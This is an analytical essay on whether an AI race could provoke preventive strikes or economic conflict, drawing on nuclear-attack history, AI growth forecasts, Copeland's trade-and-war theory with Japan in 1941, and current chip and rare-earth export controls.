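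For two decades American and Israeli leaders considered bombing Iran's nuclear sites but held back, partly because they feared retaliation. Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz, and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah had well over 100,000 rockets pointed at Israel. In the autumn of 2024 Israel killed most of Hezbollah's leaders and destroyed much of its arsenal, and Israeli aircraft damaged Iran's air defences. Iran's other main ally in the region, the Syrian government, fell that December. Israel attacked Iran six months later, and the United States joined in with bombs designed to reach the enrichment plant Iran had dug into a mountain at Fordow.

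A state that attacks to prevent a shift in power may have to keep attacking. The strikes of June 2025 badly damaged Iran's nuclear plants, but international inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Israel also killed nuclear scientists and, unlike in earlier operations, claimed responsibility at once. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* reports research suggesting that such killings may delay a programme but are unlikely to end it, and could make a country want the bomb more. Eight months after the strikes, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, and this time Iran nearly closed the strait.

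### Does fear of retaliation explain who is spared?

Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare, but governments have often considered them. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons between 1941 and 2007, most of them during wars already under way. The Allies attacked a plant in occupied Norway in the Second World War, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. He also describes many plans that governments dropped. Egypt planned to attack Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967, and India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at the last minute.

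In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. An attack, or serious consideration of one, was more likely if the two countries had fought before, if the one seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were far apart. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers.

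This appears to contradict the cases below, in which the targets that escaped could usually do more damage in return.

| Target | Possible attacker | How the target could hit back | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | United States | Invade Western Europe | Held back |
| China, 1963–64 | United States | Fight a large conventional war in Asia | Held back |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Fight a long land war, perhaps use a few nuclear bombs | Threatened, then held back |
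| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Very little, while it was fighting Iran | Attacked |
| Pakistan, 1980s | India | Fight a war and bomb Indian reactors | Held back |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Shell Seoul | Negotiated |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Fire missiles, at the risk of a war it would lose | Attacked |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States | Fire missiles, with its allies much weaker | Attacked |

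This is partly because Fuhrmann and Kreps counted plans as well as attacks. A government that prepared a raid and then cancelled it out of fear would still appear in their data. Their results therefore better explain why governments consider attacking than why they go through with it. They also studied only targets without nuclear weapons, so their results don't show whether the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attacks. Fuhrmann thinks the likely military consequences of an attack helped protect China and North Korea.

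The cases differed in more than the risk of retaliation. Iraq and Syria each had one vital reactor, so a single raid could set the programme back by years, whereas India and the United States faced a possible wider war and a less certain result. Indian officials also feared international condemnation. But the change in Israel's behaviour towards Iran is hard to explain without the risk of retaliation. Iran's nuclear programme had alarmed Israel for 20 years, and Israel launched its first large attack soon after Iran's ability to retaliate had collapsed.

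An American or Chinese AI project would be much better protected than any programme in the table, because its owner has an intact nuclear arsenal. That protection is not complete. Avey's *Tempting Fate* explains that countries without nuclear weapons sometimes fight countries that have them because they expect the war to stay too small to justify nuclear use. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991, and in June 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones to destroy Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Neither attack led to a nuclear response, though both happened during a war. Data centres have already been attacked too, when Iran bombed Amazon's facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

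### Would the leader or the follower strike?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the attack on an AI project to come from the side that is falling behind, because superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes the result as a "hyperactive" form of mutual assured destruction. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, however, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude from three scenarios that preventive war is unlikely, but that a country is more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

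Burdette and Demelash's framework has four variables: what kind of shift in power the leaders expect, how well a preventive attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether the leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last includes the fear that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes their conclusion in the newsletter *Import AI 430*: the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the first country's lead will last. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armies, leaders will feel they have time to catch up. Burdette and Demelash also recommend spreading AI development over several well-protected data centres, so that an attacker has no single target like the Osiraq reactor.

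The follower arguably has a stronger motive to attack first, because it expects to be at its rival's mercy, while the leader expects only to be matched. Katzke and Futerman think the follower might convince itself that it could keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. Jacob Stokes of CNAS has also urged Washington to consider striking Chinese data centres if China comes close to AGI first.

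But the follower would have to act before anyone had seen what AGI could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, unless the rival's AI had obviously begun to improve itself very rapidly. A country that already has AGI does not face this problem, because it knows from experience what its rival is about to gain. If its new weapons work, it may also have less to fear from retaliation. That would be the lopsided contest that Schub considers most dangerous.

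The nuclear record gives Burdette and Demelash some support. Only nuclear-armed countries have bombed a nuclear site outside an existing war, though others have done so during one. Israel, the only nuclear power in the Middle East, has attacked programmes in three countries that might have ended its monopoly. However, countries without nuclear weapons were usually weaker than their targets or the targets' friends, which is not true of China or the United States. The United States, the most powerful country to have held a nuclear monopoly, also did not attack to preserve it in the late 1940s.

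Under the inequality introduced earlier, a country that already has AGI could have more reason to strike than one that is behind. Suppose a follower thinks its rival's AGI has a 30 per cent chance of being decisive, and that the rival would then have a 50 per cent chance of using it to overthrow the follower's government, a loss of 100. A missile strike with an even chance of success would prevent an expected loss of 7.5. If the strike also carried a 10 per cent chance of a war with a loss of 100, it would add an expected loss of 10 and not be worth the risk. Now suppose a country with AGI is 90 per cent sure that a second AGI would end its primacy, a loss of 20. If its new weapons give the strike an 80 per cent chance of success and cut the risk of war to 5 per cent, the strike would prevent an expected loss of 14.4 and add an expected loss of 5.

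The follower would attack too if it put the chance of a decisive lead at 60 per cent, because the strike would then prevent an expected loss of 15. Attacking makes sense for the leader only if it has had time to build the weapons. Without them, its strike would have the same even chance of success and 10 per cent risk of war as the follower's, and would prevent an expected loss of 9 but add an expected loss of 10. If the leader were seven to nine months ahead, the follower would probably have AGI of its own before the leader could attack it safely.

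## What a rival's AI could do to a country's economy

A rival's AI might only move a country down the world's economic rankings while its people still get richer every year. It might also ruin some of the country's export industries, make the country dependent on foreign software, or leave it without software it had come to need.

A country that grows more slowly than its rival falls behind only in relative terms, but if it loses export industries, the people who work in them are worse off in absolute terms. Competition from Chinese imports eliminated about two million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, though the American economy as a whole grew. The whole country can also get poorer. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 2004 that, even under free trade, a country can end up permanently worse off when other countries get better at making what it exports. If AI-run factories abroad halved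 the world price of cars, for example, a country that sells cars to pay for its oil would get half as much oil for each car.

A country that depends on a rival's AI gets richer at first. Suppose, as an invented example, that its income would be 100 without AI, 124 with its own AI and 130 with the rival's better one. Firms that buy from the rival will probably lay off staff and stop training new ones, so a cut-off might push income down to 90 for a year. That absolute loss would leave the country worse off than if it had never used AI. On these numbers, the country would earn more on average with its own AI if the chance of a cut-off in any year were above 15 per cent. It could also buy the rival's service and keep its own as a backup, if it could switch quickly.

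Losing an industry can make a country dependent on foreign suppliers. Japan took over much of the semiconductor market in the 1980s, and by 1987 the Pentagon's Defense Science Board was warning that reliance on foreign chips endangered American precision weapons, according to the Hamiltonian Journal.

### How AI could speed up growth

A country's workforce normally grows about as fast as its population. If AI and robots could do most jobs, a country could add workers by using its income to build more machines, which would then earn the income to build still more. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), this loop would make the economy's growth rate keep rising.

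AI could also do research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of thinking AI can do grows more than 500 times faster than the amount people can do. The paper predicts a century's worth of technical progress in under ten years once AI does as much thinking as people do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) predicts that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, but its predictions about what would follow are much less certain.

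In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma (2025) simulated economies in which AI helps workers and economies in which it replaces them, up to 2045 and under many different assumptions. The economy in which AI replaced workers grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average. The median difference was 2.6 points, and a few runs with enormous growth pulled the average above it. When AI made up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce, the difference reached 25 points or more. Sytsma assumed that the AI was safe and that the change caused no major disruption.

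### What would slow it down

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent a year, an economy becomes almost 14 times larger in ten years. Even if it halved the energy it needed for each unit of output, it would need about seven times as much energy as before. It would also need far more copper, and new mines often take more than a decade to open. Chip factories take between two and a half and six and a half years to build, according to figures Sytsma uses in a later study. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation and physical limits like these. It finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but also concludes that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth.

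Some tasks may also resist automation, and they could hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links. If AI became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed, they calculate that output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of the economy's costs that those tasks account for, and σ measures how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which means not at all easily. If AI then did a third of the economy's work infinitely well, total output would rise by less than a fifth. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple.

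If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.3, even infinite productivity in 95 per cent of tasks would raise output only about 3.6 times. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people became more productive in the remaining 5 per cent.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These results are preliminary and rely on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in the past, which the two economists call a "heroic measurement". Other economists are less sure that weak links would prevent explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a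 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite weak links if automation spreads fast enough.

The best-known sceptic is Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each. If AI cut costs by 13 per cent on 5 per cent of tasks, for example, productivity would rise by about 0.65 per cent. His own upper limit for the gain is 0.66 per cent over ten years, and he thinks a gain below 0.53 per cent is more likely, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points *a year*, roughly ten times as much.

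| Forecast | What AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Takes over about 5 per cent of tasks | GDP 1.1 to 1.6 per cent higher after ten years |
| Penn Wharton | Spreads through the economy, then stops adding to growth | GDP 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Continues past automation | Growth of 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Makes the whole economy like the computer industry | Growth of nearly 10 per cent a year by 2040 |
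| Sytsma | Replaces workers and researchers | 3.8 points a year faster than with AI tools alone |
| Aschenbrenner | Becomes superintelligent | Growth of 30 per cent a year or more |

Acemoglu's GDP figure comes from MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, and the second row comes from Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). The last row comes from *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which quotes Aschenbrenner's essay.

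These forecasts differ partly because Acemoglu predicts what AI will do in the next ten years, while Sytsma asks what would happen if AI could do nearly everything. Acemoglu has said that very large gains would require something close to AGI, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026), but he doubts that such AI is near. So he could be right about the next decade even if Sytsma is right about AGI.

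### What has happened so far

There is no sign of explosive growth yet. American output per hour rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is close to the average since 1947. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that growth has averaged 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. AI can't explain all of this improvement, because the period began three years before ChatGPT came out.

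AI may explain some of the rise in output per hour. The economist Alex Imas used to think that the gains in studies of individual workers had not reached the national figures, but he changed his mind in March after a large upward revision to the data (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, 2026). But RAND points out that output per hour can also rise because workers have more skills or more equipment. A boom in building data centres could therefore raise it before AI makes anyone better at their job.

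The statistics are also too noisy to test Acemoglu's forecast. The government recently raised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent, a revision more than ten times the effect he expects AI to have in a year. The data do show that growth of 10 or 30 per cent is still a projection.

### Nine times as rich in ten years

Suppose two countries each have an income of 100, and AI lets one grow at 30 per cent a year while the other grows at 4 per cent. After ten years the leader's income is 1,379 and the follower's is 148. The follower's income has grown by nearly half, but the leader's is now about nine times as large.

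This assumes that the follower never gets the technology. The table shows how much difference it makes if it does.

| What the follower does | Follower's income after ten years | Leader's income as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Goes without the leader's AI | 148 | 9.3 |
| Buys AI services and grows at 12 per cent | 311 | 4.4 |
| Copies the AI after five years, then grows at 30 per cent | 452 | 3.1 |
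| Copies it after five years, then grows at 40 per cent | 654 | 2.1 |
| Copies it after two years, then grows at 30 per cent | 882 | 1.6 |
| Copies it after seven months, then grows at 30 per cent | 1,210 | 1.1 |

The fourth row takes into account that copying is easier than inventing, which is partly why Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. The arithmetic is the same whether the follower steals the technology, buys it or works it out alone. Chinese laboratories have already made up for some of their chip shortage with more efficient designs, such as models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

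The last row assumes that China stays seven months behind, its average lag since 2023. Even growth of 30 per cent would then put the United States just 14 per cent ahead. The country with the best models also might not grow fastest. Acemoglu thinks China is ahead in using AI in manufacturing, and the Council on Foreign Relations argues that labour markets, public finances and people's readiness for AI may matter as much as the models.

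### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A short delay would matter more if growth kept accelerating. In Forethought's simplest model, doubling an economy's size doubles its growth rate. If one country starts with an income of 60 and another with 40, the second reaches only 100 by the time the first reaches 600. The first country's income has then risen from one and a half times the second's to six times.

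Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought therefore thinks a country would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. It considers this share possible for a country that leads in AI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

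The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, and Forethought doubts that it could. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. Washington could ban such sales, but American companies would lose a lot of money and might lose their customers to Chinese ones. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would become rare once AI did all the research, because no human employees would know the secrets. That would make theft harder, but customers could still take robots apart to learn how they work.

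Sytsma (2026) models the question more formally in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, giving one economy a head start of three months to two years and simulating the next 20 years. In about 20 per cent of the runs, the follower was on course to catch up. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the head start and how fast investment responded, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower, which requires growing about 26 percentage points a year faster.

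These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not probabilities. Nearly all the hundredfold gaps occurred in runs where a lead in AI was self-reinforcing, and his range of assumptions made it so in about five of every eight runs. He presents the results as a guide to how a lead might grow, not as a forecast.

### When a growth gap becomes dangerous

Forethought observes that a country could outgrow the others without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. Its rivals would have no hostile act to respond to. But Forethought also thinks an overwhelming gap would probably require the leading country to withhold technology that foreigners wanted to buy, much as the US already restricts exports of advanced chips. Rivals would therefore have good reason to see an extreme gap as deliberate.

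The political danger could come before the military one. A much richer country can offer loans, markets and AI services to the follower's allies and hire away the follower's scientists. The military danger depends on what the leader buys. If the leader were nine times richer and the follower spent 5 per cent of its income on its armed forces, the leader could match that spending with about half of 1 per cent of its own income.

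A poor country with a secure nuclear arsenal could lose its allies and export markets and still be safe from conquest. North Korea's economy is roughly a sixtieth the size of South Korea's, but nobody has tried to invade it since it tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. Sytsma similarly warns that a decisive economic advantage does not guarantee that a country can force others to obey it.

However, a rival's great wealth might weaken the protection a poorer country gets from its arsenal. Even if an interceptor costs ten times as much as the missile it stops, as in Pimpale's example, a rival nine times as rich could almost afford to buy one for every new missile while spending the same share of its income as the poorer country. The poorer country would then have to find a way around the missile defences, as Fearon thinks it could.

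If the follower wanted to slow the leader down instead, it would have to start early. Sytsma simulated strong measures to restrict the leader's computing power and investment, starting when the leader became five times as rich as the follower. When AI leads were self-reinforcing, the measures prevented a hundredfold gap in only about 12 per cent of the runs that would otherwise have reached one, compared with 93 per cent when leads were not self-reinforcing. In the example where the leader's economy grows by 30 per cent a year and the follower's by 4 per cent, the leader becomes twice as rich after about three years and five times as rich after seven. By then, the follower might have only its nuclear weapons left to rely on.

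## When economic loss has led to war

In the summer of 1941 the United States stopped selling oil to Japan, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. In the 1980s Japanese carmakers and chipmakers took a large share of the market from American companies, and the United States responded with tariffs and quotas. Cases like these suggest that leaders will sometimes risk war over economic strangulation, such as the oil embargo, but seldom over commercial rivalry. Law & Liberty's *Trade Expectations and the Outbreak of Wars* similarly observes that few wars have openly been about market share.

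One reason to expect this difference is that economic strangulation acts faster. Another is that an army can capture an oilfield to get the oil, but it can't make foreigners buy its country's cars.

A country that can't sell its exports eventually can't pay for its imports. In the 1930s Japan paid for American oil and scrap iron partly by selling silk, so the collapse of silk prices in the Depression made both harder to buy.

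### Copeland's theory of trade and war

Liberal theorists of international relations think trade makes war less likely because fighting would interrupt it. Realists, who think states mainly seek power and security, reply that a country may fight to escape its dependence on a rival. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder, 2016) notes that considerable evidence supports both views. Dale Copeland tries to reconcile them in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), arguing that a dependent country will keep the peace if its leaders expect trade to continue, but may fight if they expect their partner to cut it off.

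In Copeland's example, a country has an income of 100 without trade and 110 with it. If its partner later cuts it off, its income falls to 85, because it has come to rely on foreign supplies. Liberals count the 10 it gained from trade, and realists count the 15 it loses compared with never having traded. Copeland measures its dependence as the whole fall of 25, from 110 to 85.

Suppose that, instead of risking a cut-off, the country could fight a war to secure its supplies, and that the war would leave it with an average income of 95 after all costs. Leaders who cared only about income should then fight if they thought a cut-off was more than 60 per cent likely.

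McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016) debate the book with Copeland in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*. One reviewer, Patrick Shea, objects that the country could rebuild its old industries and get back to 100. Copeland replies that this might take five years, and its rivals could have reached 115 to 130 by then. In his theory, leaders care about trade because it affects their country's relative power, so an economic loss matters to them largely as a threat to primacy or military defence.

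Copeland tested the theory on 40 great-power crises and wars between 1790 and 1991, using documents to find out what leaders expected. He claims that 86.7 per cent of the cases support it. He must have left some cases out of this figure, because 86.7 per cent of 40 is not a whole number. The figure would fit 26 cases out of 30.

Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer, points out that Copeland never defines a great power. China counts as one in the Opium War of 1839 but not in the Korean War. The Cold War accounts for 11 cases and the Napoleonic Wars for only one. A more serious problem is that every case ended in a crisis or a war, so the sample can't show how often leaders expected a cut-off and did nothing violent.

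*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) adds that Copeland doesn't trace leaders' expectations to anything an outsider could measure. That makes his theory hard to use for prediction. It is more convincing as a description of how some leaders have reasoned, and Copeland's best example of this is Japan.

### Japan's shrinking oil reserve

Japan imported 90 per cent of its oil, and about three-quarters or more of those imports came from the United States, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009). The only other convenient supplier was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. From mid-1940 the United States banned sales to Japan of high-octane aviation fuel, scrap iron, steel and copper, one after another, but it let most oil through.

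In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, from which they could attack the Indies and British Malaya. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's money in the United States. Record says that he meant to release enough for limited oil purchases, because he thought a complete embargo would drive Japan to seize the Indies. But Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau at the Treasury blocked every Japanese request, which made the embargo complete. Roosevelt found out in August and let it stand. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and resulted from a policy dating back to just after the First World War.

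Japan had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less if it fought a large campaign. On 6 September Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the planning board, told a conference attended by the emperor that the fuel would run out by the following June or July. In November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, said the armed forces had two years of fuel left and warned that Japan would become a "third-class nation". Both officials thought waiting would make Japan weaker.

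The American navy was also growing fast. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from 70 per cent of the American fleet's size in 1941 to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. So Japan had to fight while it still had enough fuel to seize more, and before the United States finished building its new warships.

Few of Japan's leaders expected an outright victory. A paper for the September conference called an American surrender almost impossible. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had said he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year" but had no confidence about a second or third year. The plan was to take South-East Asia, fortify the Pacific islands and make each one so bloody to recapture that the Americans would negotiate peace. The plan relied on the belief that Americans were too soft for a long war.

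The United States would restore trade only if Japan left both China and Indochina. Many in Tokyo feared that it would then demand that Japan give up Manchuria and even Korea, and Japan could hardly have refused while it still depended on American oil. This is another case of the commitment problem, because the United States had no way to guarantee that it would ask for nothing more. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, argued that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or gave in, and so had to fight. If leaders think giving in is as bad as defeat, even a small chance of victory is enough to justify a war.

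They were wrong about that. The war killed roughly three million Japanese, and Japan lost its whole empire. It then became one of the richest countries in the world while importing nearly all its oil and relying on the American navy to protect the shipping route.

### Did Japan's conquests cause both the embargo and the war?

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937, long before it ran short of oil. Record considers this expansion the root cause of the war. It led the Americans to cut off Japan's oil, and it also set Japan on course for conflict with them in South-East Asia. The fighting in China increased Japan's dependence on American oil. On this view, the embargo was a step towards war that a less aggressive government would never have faced.

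Japan's leaders could have ended the oil embargo by giving up their conquests. They refused, so the embargo alone can't explain their decision to go to war. They were defending their empire and their country's rank among the great powers as well as its fuel supply.

Copeland himself thinks that a deal with Washington would not have kept the peace, because Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union. He thinks Roosevelt kept the embargo partly to prevent this, since the Soviet Union was barely holding out against Germany. If he is right, the embargo changed which country Japan attacked next, but Japan would have started another war without it.

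Shea asks why Japan didn't attack before the embargo if fear of a cut-off drove it to war. Copeland answers that Tokyo first tried three rounds of diplomacy and moved decisively towards war only in late November. That is plausible, but it suggests leaders will tolerate a lot of bad news about trade while they still have reserves and someone to negotiate with.

Japan and the United States seem to have become enemies because of Japan's expansion, and to have gone to war in 1941 because of the embargo. The case is good evidence that economic strangulation can push an aggressive government into a war it expects to lose, but much weaker evidence about a government that wasn't already conquering its neighbours.

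### The Straits of Tiran, and embargoes without wars

On 22 May 1967 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and to other ships carrying strategic goods to Eilat. Most of Israel's oil came through Eilat, its southern port, which ships reached through the straits. Israel had warned since 1957 that it would treat a closure as grounds for war. Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June.

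Israel could still have brought the oil to its Mediterranean ports by a longer and more expensive route, however, so it was not close to strangulation. Nasser had also sent his army into Sinai and expelled the UN peacekeepers there. Israel had called up its reservists in response, and its economy couldn't run for long without them. The closure probably mattered more as a test of whether Israel would carry out its threats than for the oil, so the case only modestly supports the thesis.

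Most embargoes do not lead to war. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues studied 174 uses of economic sanctions between 1914 and 2000 in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), and very few of the targets responded by starting a war. Cuba has been under a US embargo since the early 1960s and has not started a war over it. When the United States cut grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, the Soviets bought more grain from Argentina.

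In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States, and the world price roughly quadrupled within months. British intelligence officials thought the Americans might consider seizing oilfields in the Gulf. But the United States still produced most of its own oil, so it could wait. It negotiated instead, and most of the producers lifted the embargo the following March.

These cases make embargoes look slightly more harmless than they are, because governments mostly impose them on countries too weak to fight back. But they show how unusual Japan's position was. It had no other supplier and little time, and it could capture a new source of oil from European countries that were busy fighting Germany or already under German occupation.

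### When commerce did lead to war

The trade conflict between the United States and Japan in the 1980s never came close to violence. Japan agreed in 1981 to limit its car exports, and in 1987 Washington put 100 per cent tariffs on some Japanese electronics in a dispute over computer chips. But Japan was an ally with American troops on its soil, so war was unlikely anyway. The American jobs lost to Chinese imports after 1999 are a better test of whether economic loss leads to war, because China is a military rival. That loss also led to tariffs rather than fighting.

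The Anglo-Dutch wars of the seventeenth century, which fall outside Copeland's period, are the obvious counter-example. In the 1650s Dutch ships carried much of Europe's trade, including goods that English merchants thought they should carry themselves. England's Navigation Act of 1651 shut the Dutch out of much of this business, and the two countries went to war the next year. In 1664, before the second war formally began, the English attacked Dutch trading posts in West Africa and took New Amsterdam, now New York. George Monck, one of England's commanders, supposedly said that the reason for the war hardly mattered, because England wanted more of the trade the Dutch had.

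Some historians doubt that trade was the main cause of the Anglo-Dutch wars. Steven Pincus argues in *Protestantism and Patriotism* (1996) that religion and politics mattered more. The third war, which began in 1672, owed a lot to Charles II's secret alliance with France. But the attacks of 1664 are hard to explain without commercial greed.

War was a much better way to take trade then than it is now. A navy could capture merchant ships, cargoes and colonies, and the English took more than a thousand Dutch ships in the first war alone. Many people believed the world had a fixed amount of trade, so England's trade could grow only at Dutch expense. War at sea also did relatively little damage on land, although in 1667 the Dutch sailed up the Medway, burned several English warships and towed away the flagship.

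A government couldn't capture a rival's AI customers in this way, but it could damage the rival's data centres and hope that its own companies would win those customers. On the invented scale used earlier, a commercial loss of 10 would justify covert sabotage if leaders thought the loss more than 40 per cent likely, but even a certain loss would not justify a missile strike with a one in ten chance of starting a major war.

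### American controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It loosened the rules in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began to consider, case by case, applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from an older generation. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of such chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

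The Chinese government is keeping out chips that Washington has agreed to sell. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that Beijing approves each purchase separately and that ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 chips each. A country already desperate for chips would be unlikely to turn them away, but the policy fits Copeland's theory if Chinese leaders expect Washington to cut them off later and want to become less dependent on it first.

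Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. On 19 November the Commerce Department published a rule to limit this, with immediate effect. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives China-based companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly 750 H200s, far too few to train a leading model. Because the rule covers shipments of chips, it should mainly slow the growth of rented computing.

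China's own chips can partly replace Nvidia's. According to a leaked transcript cited by Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek's founder said he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and got 16,000, and that he expected the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. Chinese laboratories increasingly use domestic chips to run their models but still train them on Nvidia's.

The main difference from oil is that a chip keeps working for years, whereas Japan's oil reserve shrank every time a ship left port. Suppose China could buy no more advanced chips, and America's stock doubled every year. China could still run everything it runs today, but in three years America's advantage in computing would be eight times as large. That would threaten China's primacy, and perhaps eventually its military defence, without shrinking its economy.

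### The machines that make the chips

Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so cutting off spare parts and engineers would do more immediate damage than refusing to sell new machines. China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, but its factories are thought to have more than 300 older ones from the Dutch company ASML. Huawei's AI chips depend on them, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

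The MATCH Act, a bipartisan American bill introduced in April 2026, would ban sales of these older machines to China and end the servicing of those already in its advanced factories. American toolmakers already face a servicing ban, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the Netherlands and Japan still allow servicing. The bill would give both countries 150 days to match the American rules before Washington tried to impose them on Dutch and Japanese companies.

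The bill isn't law. The Dutch government has rejected it, and on 12 November three US House committee chairmen asked Congress to add it to the annual defence bill, as National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access* reports.

Two Chinese memory-chip makers have already stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). But without ASML's engineers, Chinese factories would produce more and more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months, about as long as Japan's oil would have lasted. China isn't known to use any machine of its own in volume production, though its engineers might learn to repair or copy the Dutch ones. China could also still import ordinary chips, so its factories and navy wouldn't stop.

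### Chinese controls on rare earths

China has a similar hold over the United States. Rare earths are 17 metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, missiles and aircraft. China produces about 69 per cent of the world's supply and has 85 per cent of the capacity to process it, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar*. In 2024 it also supplied 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal used in radar and power electronics, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*.

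In April 2025 Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The following month Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets. In October Beijing announced much wider controls, which would have covered foreign products containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths.

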